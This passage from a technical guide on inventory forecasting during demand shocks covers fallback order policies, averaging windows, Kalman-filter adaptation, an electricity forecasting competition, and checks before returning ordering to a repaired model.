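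Fildes and Goodwin note that planners also adjust a forecast because the previous one had a large error. After a surge, that could mean responding to the same event twice. In the shop that ordered 800 units, the policy had already raised its forecast from 100 to 200. If a planner saw the week's demand of 500 and raised the forecast again, to 300, the order would grow to 1,100. The review screen should therefore show how much the policy has already changed the forecast.

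These results don't separate sudden shocks from ordinary trading, so they don't show whether reviewers would improve orders during a lockdown or a viral surge. The earlier review of retail forecasting found that planners' judgement replaced many model forecasts early in the pandemic, but that doesn't show that the resulting orders were better.

A retailer can collect its own evidence by recording the system's original order beside every override and later estimating what each would have cost. This comparison is biased if reviewers change only the orders they find suspicious. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues used two field experiments to measure the effect of managers' overrides on pricing at Zalando, a European online retailer. To run an experiment on orders, a retailer could send a random selection of low-risk flagged orders unchanged and give the rest to reviewers. If the experiment ran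 all the time, it would already be under way when a shock arrived.

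## Fallback, retraining and return to the model after an alarm

After an alarm, the shop still has to send an order on Monday, so a fallback policy has to set the quantity until someone has repaired the model and shown that it works again.

### What sets the orders in the meantime

The simplest fallback freezes the forecast at its last trusted value. The example item's forecast stays at 100 and its level at 329. This works well for a data fault or a short spike. But if demand settles at 160, then from the third week on the shop ends each week 151 units short, at a cost of 604 a week. A frozen forecast also doesn't account for Christmas, so it is better to freeze the model's parameters and keep updating the calendar. The shop should not freeze the order itself. If demand falls to 20, a fixed order of 100 adds 80 units to the stock every week, whereas a fixed level cuts the order to 20.

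A short-window average follows a lasting change, but it overreacts to a brief peak, and empty shelves hold down the sales figures it uses.

In a scenario forecast, a planner writes down a path for demand and the date the forecast expires. The planner can use information that isn't in the data, such as a supplier's letter about a factory closure. The method does harm when the planner is too optimistic or nobody revisits the forecast. Planners also can't write one for each of several thousand products.

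In a shortage, the supplier may ration its customers, and its allocation then determines how much each one receives. If it shares stock in proportion to orders, a shop that wants 300 units and expects to receive half its order will order 600, and will get all 600 if supply recovers that week. Sharing stock in proportion to past sales penalises shops that ran out. Suppose two shops each face demand of 500 units, but one had only 129 to sell and the other had 400. If the supplier divides 600 units in proportion to recorded sales, the first shop receives 146 and the second 454.

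The table applies these fallbacks to the week when demand jumped to 500 and customers waited for stock. The right order was 500 if the surge was over and 1,700 if it continued.

| Fallback | Order | If demand returns to 100 | If demand stays at 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen forecast of 100 | 500 | Correct | 1,200 too few |
| Four-week average | 800 | 300 too many | 900 too few |
| One-week average | 1,700 | 1,200 too many | Correct |
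| Planner's forecast of 300 | 1,100 | 600 too many | 600 too few |
| Supplier allocation of 400 | 400 | 100 too few | 1,300 too few |

The choice of fallback should depend on the likely cause of the alarm. A retailer can agree the fallback for each cause in advance, for example a frozen forecast for a suspected data fault and a planner's forecast for an announced lockdown.

### How many weeks to average

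An average of the last n weeks takes n weeks to absorb a lasting change fully. With three weeks to cover, the order is

latest demand + (3 / n) × (latest demand − demand n weeks earlier).

With a one-week average, the order is four times the latest week's demand minus three times the previous week's, so it amplifies all the noise in demand. If 20 extra customers happen to come in one week, the shop orders 80 extra units, then 60 fewer than normal the next week.

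The table compares window lengths, with safety stock fixed at 29. The last column shows the shortage after demand steps from 100 to 160. It excludes the first three weeks because no order placed in response to the change can have arrived by then.

| Weeks in the average | Standard deviation of orders in quiet weeks | Cost per quiet week | Further unit-weeks short after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
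| 1 | 100 | 107 | 0 |
| 2 | 58 | 81 | 61 |
| 4 | 38 | 66 | 183 |
| 8 | 29 | 57 | 434 |
| 52 | 21 | 50 | 3,218 |

The quiet-week figures ignore that an order can't be negative, which matters mainly for the one-week average. The one-week average costs about 41 more than the four-week average in each quiet week and saves about 645 after each step, so it is worthwhile only if such steps come at least every 16 weeks or so. A shop should not use the one-week average permanently, but it could use a short window for a few weeks after an alarm, much as Instacart shortened its data history in 2020.

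Another option is to restart the average at the change, using one week of data, then two, then three, and so on. If demand has risen to 160 and stays there, the forecast is centred on 160 immediately, and its random error shrinks from 20 units to 10 over four weeks. But if the 160 was a single odd week, the restarted average gives forecasts of 160, 130, 120, 115 and 112 over the next five weeks, while an ordinary four-week average gives 115 for four weeks and then returns to 100.

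### Adapting the model to the new conditions

A Kalman filter adjusts a model after each observation by an amount that depends on how uncertain the current estimate is. For the example item, the new forecast is

old forecast + gain × (demand − old forecast),

where the gain is the variance of the estimated average divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of weekly demand. In quiet times, the estimated average might have a standard deviation of 5. The gain is then 25 / (25 + 400) = 0.06, and demand of 160 raises the forecast from 100 to only 104. If someone marks a break, the program raises that standard deviation, say to 60. The gain becomes 3,600 / 4,000 = 0.9 and the forecast rises to 154. The gain then falls to 0.47 the next week, so the forecast soon becomes steadier again.

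Obst and colleagues compared this with other methods on French electricity demand during the 2020 lockdown. The table shows average percentage errors.

| Method | 16 March to 15 April | 16 April to 7 June |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Heavier weight on recent data | 3.94% | 1.97% |
| Kalman filter without a marked break | 3.66% | 1.89% |
| Kalman filter with a marked break | 2.73% | 1.62% |
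| Further training on lockdown data | 2.78% | 1.80% |
| Weighted combination of models | 2.54% | 1.49% |

Marking the break helped most in the first month. The combination gave more weight to models that had recently improved its forecasts. Adding a crude model that treated every day as a Saturday cut the combination's error in the first month from 3.01% to 2.54%, even though that model had an error of 6.09% by itself. It helped because it forecast too little demand while the others forecast too much.

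A marker can also cover the whole shock period. *Handling Shocks*, a page in the documentation for Facebook's forecasting program Prophet, demonstrates this with pedestrian counts in Melbourne. With default settings, Prophet treated the lockdown falls and the rebounds as part of its trend and forecast an optimistic recovery. Entering four lockdowns as one-off holidays made the forecast more moderate. When Prophet fitted separate weekly patterns before and after March 2020, the busiest day moved from Friday to Saturday.

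During a shock, however, the user of this kind of marker still has to answer the hardest question, which is whether the shock will continue. After two weeks of demand at 500 for the example item, the model forecasts about 500 for next week if the user extends the marker and 100 if the user ends it.

Removing the shock from the training data is simpler. Lenza and Primiceri (2022) found in *How to estimate a vector autoregression after March 2020* that this may be acceptable for estimating an economic model's parameters but not for forecasting, because it can understate uncertainty. For the example item, the standard deviation of weekly demand is about 58 in a year with 51 normal weeks and one week at 500, compared with 20 without that week. Safety stock based on 58 would be too high in ordinary weeks, while safety stock based on 20 would ignore the possibility of another such surge. The shop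 can leave the week out when it estimates average demand and keep it as a separate stress scenario.

Excluding crisis observations from a model's estimation can still work once the worst of the crisis is over. *Real-Time Forecasting with a (Standard) Mixed-Frequency VAR During a Pandemic* (2024) describes an American economic model whose developers made only this change. The model forecast poorly in the second quarter of 2020, then matched the median professional forecaster.

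### A live competition after the lockdowns

*Day-Ahead Electricity Demand Forecasting Competition* (Farrokhabadi, Browell and colleagues, 2022) describes a direct test of adaptation. Entrants forecast a city's hourly electricity demand 16 to 40 hours ahead for 30 days in January and February 2021. They had data going back to March 2017 and received each new day's figures only after submitting a forecast. Of the 239 people or teams that registered, 37 entered the evaluation and 20 finished.

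The benchmark forecast repeated demand from the most recent complete day of the same type (weekday, Saturday or Sunday). Farrokhabadi, in *Day-Ahead Electricity Demand Forecasting*, lists its average error as 15.5 megawatts (MW). The winners' error was 10.8 MW, about 1% of average demand, and the second and third entries were both at about 11.9 MW. Ten of the 20 finishers did worse than the benchmark, and only nine did significantly better. Statistical tests found no significant difference among the entries in second to fifth place.

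All the leading teams whose methods Farrokhabadi and colleagues summarise retrained or updated their models on recent data. Three of the top four also combined many models according to recent performance. Florian Ziel, who came third, describes one such combination in *Smoothed Bernstein Online Aggregation for Day-Ahead Electricity Demand Forecasting* (2021).

In *State-Space Models Win the IEEE DataPort Competition*, the winners, de Vilmarest and Goude (2021), trained several models on data up to January 2020 and adapted most of them with Kalman filters. The table gives errors in MW for four kinds of model. Each includes a correction based on its latest errors, even in the row without a filter.

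| Adaptation | Autoregressive | Linear | Additive | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 14.6 | 22.8 | 22.7 | 16.7 |
| Steady adaptation | 14.4 | 14.9 | 15.3 | 13.0 |
| Steady, with a break in March 2020 | 16.2 | 13.6 | 14.3 | 12.3 |
| Faster adaptation, set using 2020 data | 14.3 | 11.2 | 12.4 | 12.4 |

Marking the break helped three of the four models a little and hurt the autoregressive model, which forecasts from past demand alone. When the filter assumed constant parameters apart from the break, marking it raised the additive model's error from 17.0 to 28.4. Marking the break worked much better in the French results, perhaps because they covered the first weeks after the change. By early 2021 the break was more than ten months old, and the speed of ongoing adaptation mattered more. The best speed can also change. De Vilmarest and Goude report that the fastest setting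 had not been the best on earlier data.

The winners also made their own forecasts worse by repeatedly changing the combination by hand, at one point relying on a single model because it had been the best in the previous week. If they had kept their first procedure, their error would have been 10.51 MW instead of 10.84 MW. They concluded that the month before the test would have been a better guide than the shorter periods they used. A planner who replaces the fallback every week is likely to make the same mistake.

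Farrokhabadi and colleagues caution that the entrants trained on many months of pandemic data, so the results do not show how the methods would handle a different shock. The competition also began long after the first lockdown. A retailer would adapt more slowly, because 30 updates would take 30 weeks instead of 30 days for the example item, and stockouts would hide some of the item's demand. Even so, the competition is good evidence that a repaired model should have to beat a simple benchmark before it returns to use.

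### Giving the model the date of the change

Retraining takes time, and further training can fail, as the adapter for weekend traffic did. Dudley, Bi and colleagues instead added the timing of the change to a pretrained model's inputs, without altering the model (*In-Context Learning Under Regime Change*, 2026).

They first trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, on artificial series in which a linear relationship changed once. The networks were given no information about the date of the change, a range of possible dates, the exact date in advance, or the exact date just afterwards. Error rose at the change in every case, but by far the least in the networks given the exact date in advance. The networks given the date just afterwards matched them after one step, while the others needed several more observations.

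Dudley and colleagues also prove that a transformer can come close to the best possible forecast when the date of the change is uncertain. That forecast is an average of the forecasts for each possible date, weighted by probability. Suppose the example item sells 98, 102, 155 and 165 units. The forecast should be 160 if demand changed in the third week and 130 if it never changed. If the probability of a change is 90%, the weighted forecast is 157. The proof covers a single change in a linear relationship, and it shows that suitable network settings exist but not that training will find them.

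In a test on real data, a pretrained model forecast infectious diseases in Thailand around changes in government policy. Adding the distance to the policy date as an input reduced the error by about 25% for forecasts made shortly before the change, but the advantage shrank as new observations arrived. In a second test, adding the dates of US Federal Reserve announcements lowered the average error for a short-term interest rate and a share index.

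In the disease test, however, every version of the model also received the expected direction of the change. A retailer would need someone to supply both the date and the direction for each product. For a lockdown, staff can take the date from the government's announcement, but the rush in German shops began before the autumn restrictions did. Buyers would also have to judge whether sales of each product will rise, as with toilet tissue, or fall, as with sandwiches. For a viral video, nobody knows the date in advance, so the retailer has to get it from an alarm, which takes 2.6 weeks on average to detect a rise to 160.

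The tester should therefore repeat the test with a wrong date and a wrong direction. Suppose demand rose from 100 to 160 two weeks ago. If the shop restarts its average a week too early, the forecast is (100 + 160 + 160) / 3 = 140. If it restarts a week too late, the forecast is still centred on 160 but uses only one week of data. For a simple average, a slightly late date does less harm than a slightly early one.

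### Returning control to the model

Before the model places orders again, it should run in shadow mode. Each Monday, the software records the model's forecasts and orders but sends the fallback's orders to the supplier. Reviewers can then compare both policies from the same real stock position. They should also simulate several weeks in which the model's own orders determine its stock, because orders that each look reasonable can still add up to a surplus.

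The retailer has to choose the length of the shadow run and the error limits in advance. Suppose forecast errors for the example item have a standard deviation of 20 and are independent from week to week. The table shows how often three possible rules would approve an accurate model and one whose forecasts are 30 units too low on average.

| Rule over four weeks | Accurate model passes | Biased model passes |
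|---|---|---|
| All four errors within 33 units | 66% | 10% |
| At least three errors within 33 units | 95% | 41% |
| Average error within 20 units | 95% | 16% |

The last rule best separates biased models from accurate ones. The first rule stops slightly more of the biased models, but it also rejects a third of the accurate ones. Errors of +60 and −60 would cancel out under the last rule, so the model should also have to match the fallback's cost over the same weeks. Four weeks of one-week-ahead forecasts are not enough either, because the order depends on demand over three weeks. The shop can score the first three-week forecast only after three weeks and the fourth after six, and the four forecasts cover overlapping weeks.

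The retailer should return products to the model in groups, starting with those that have steady demand, a long shelf life and reliable suppliers. Each group should pass the checks separately, because the average across groups can look good even when the forecasts for one group are biased. A random sample of each group can stay on the fallback for a few more weeks for comparison.

Returning to the model can itself cause a surge in orders. If the fallback has kept the level at 329 while demand settled at 160, a correct model raises it to 509, and the first order is 180 units larger than it would have been. For 1,000 similar items from one supplier, that means 180,000 extra units in one week. The retailer can spread the increase over several weeks, starting with the products that are closest to running out. It should also set stricter limits for returning to the model than for leaving it, so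 that control doesn't switch back and forth and move the level by 180 units each time.

### Testing the end of the shock

A system that adapts well at the start of a shock can fail at the end, when data from the shock itself become misleading. This can leave a retailer overstocked, as Target was in 2022, so the tester should test the end of the shock as a separate scenario. That scenario should start with the stock, outstanding orders, markers and fallback that the shock left in place.

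The alarm may stay on long after demand returns to normal. The cumulative-sum detector adds 50 a week while demand is 160, so after ten weeks its total is 500. When demand returns to 100, the total falls by only 10 a week and stays above the alarm threshold of 100 for almost 40 weeks. The shop should reset the detector after an alarm and centre it on the new level of 160. A detector for falls from that level, with the same allowance of 10, adds 50 a week once demand is back at 100 and raises an alarm in the third week.

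A bad model can also look good once the shock ends. A model that forecast 100 throughout the shock will be accurate as soon as demand returns to 100, and may pass four weeks of shadow running without ever having adapted. Reviewers should therefore also check the forecasts it made during the shock.

Demand may also fall below normal before it recovers, as it did for German toilet tissue. If the shop treats a slump to 36 units as the new normal, it will set its level at 137 and be 163 units short by the third week after demand returns to 100. The tester should run at least three endings: a direct return to normal, a slump followed by recovery, and a partial fall to a lasting higher level.
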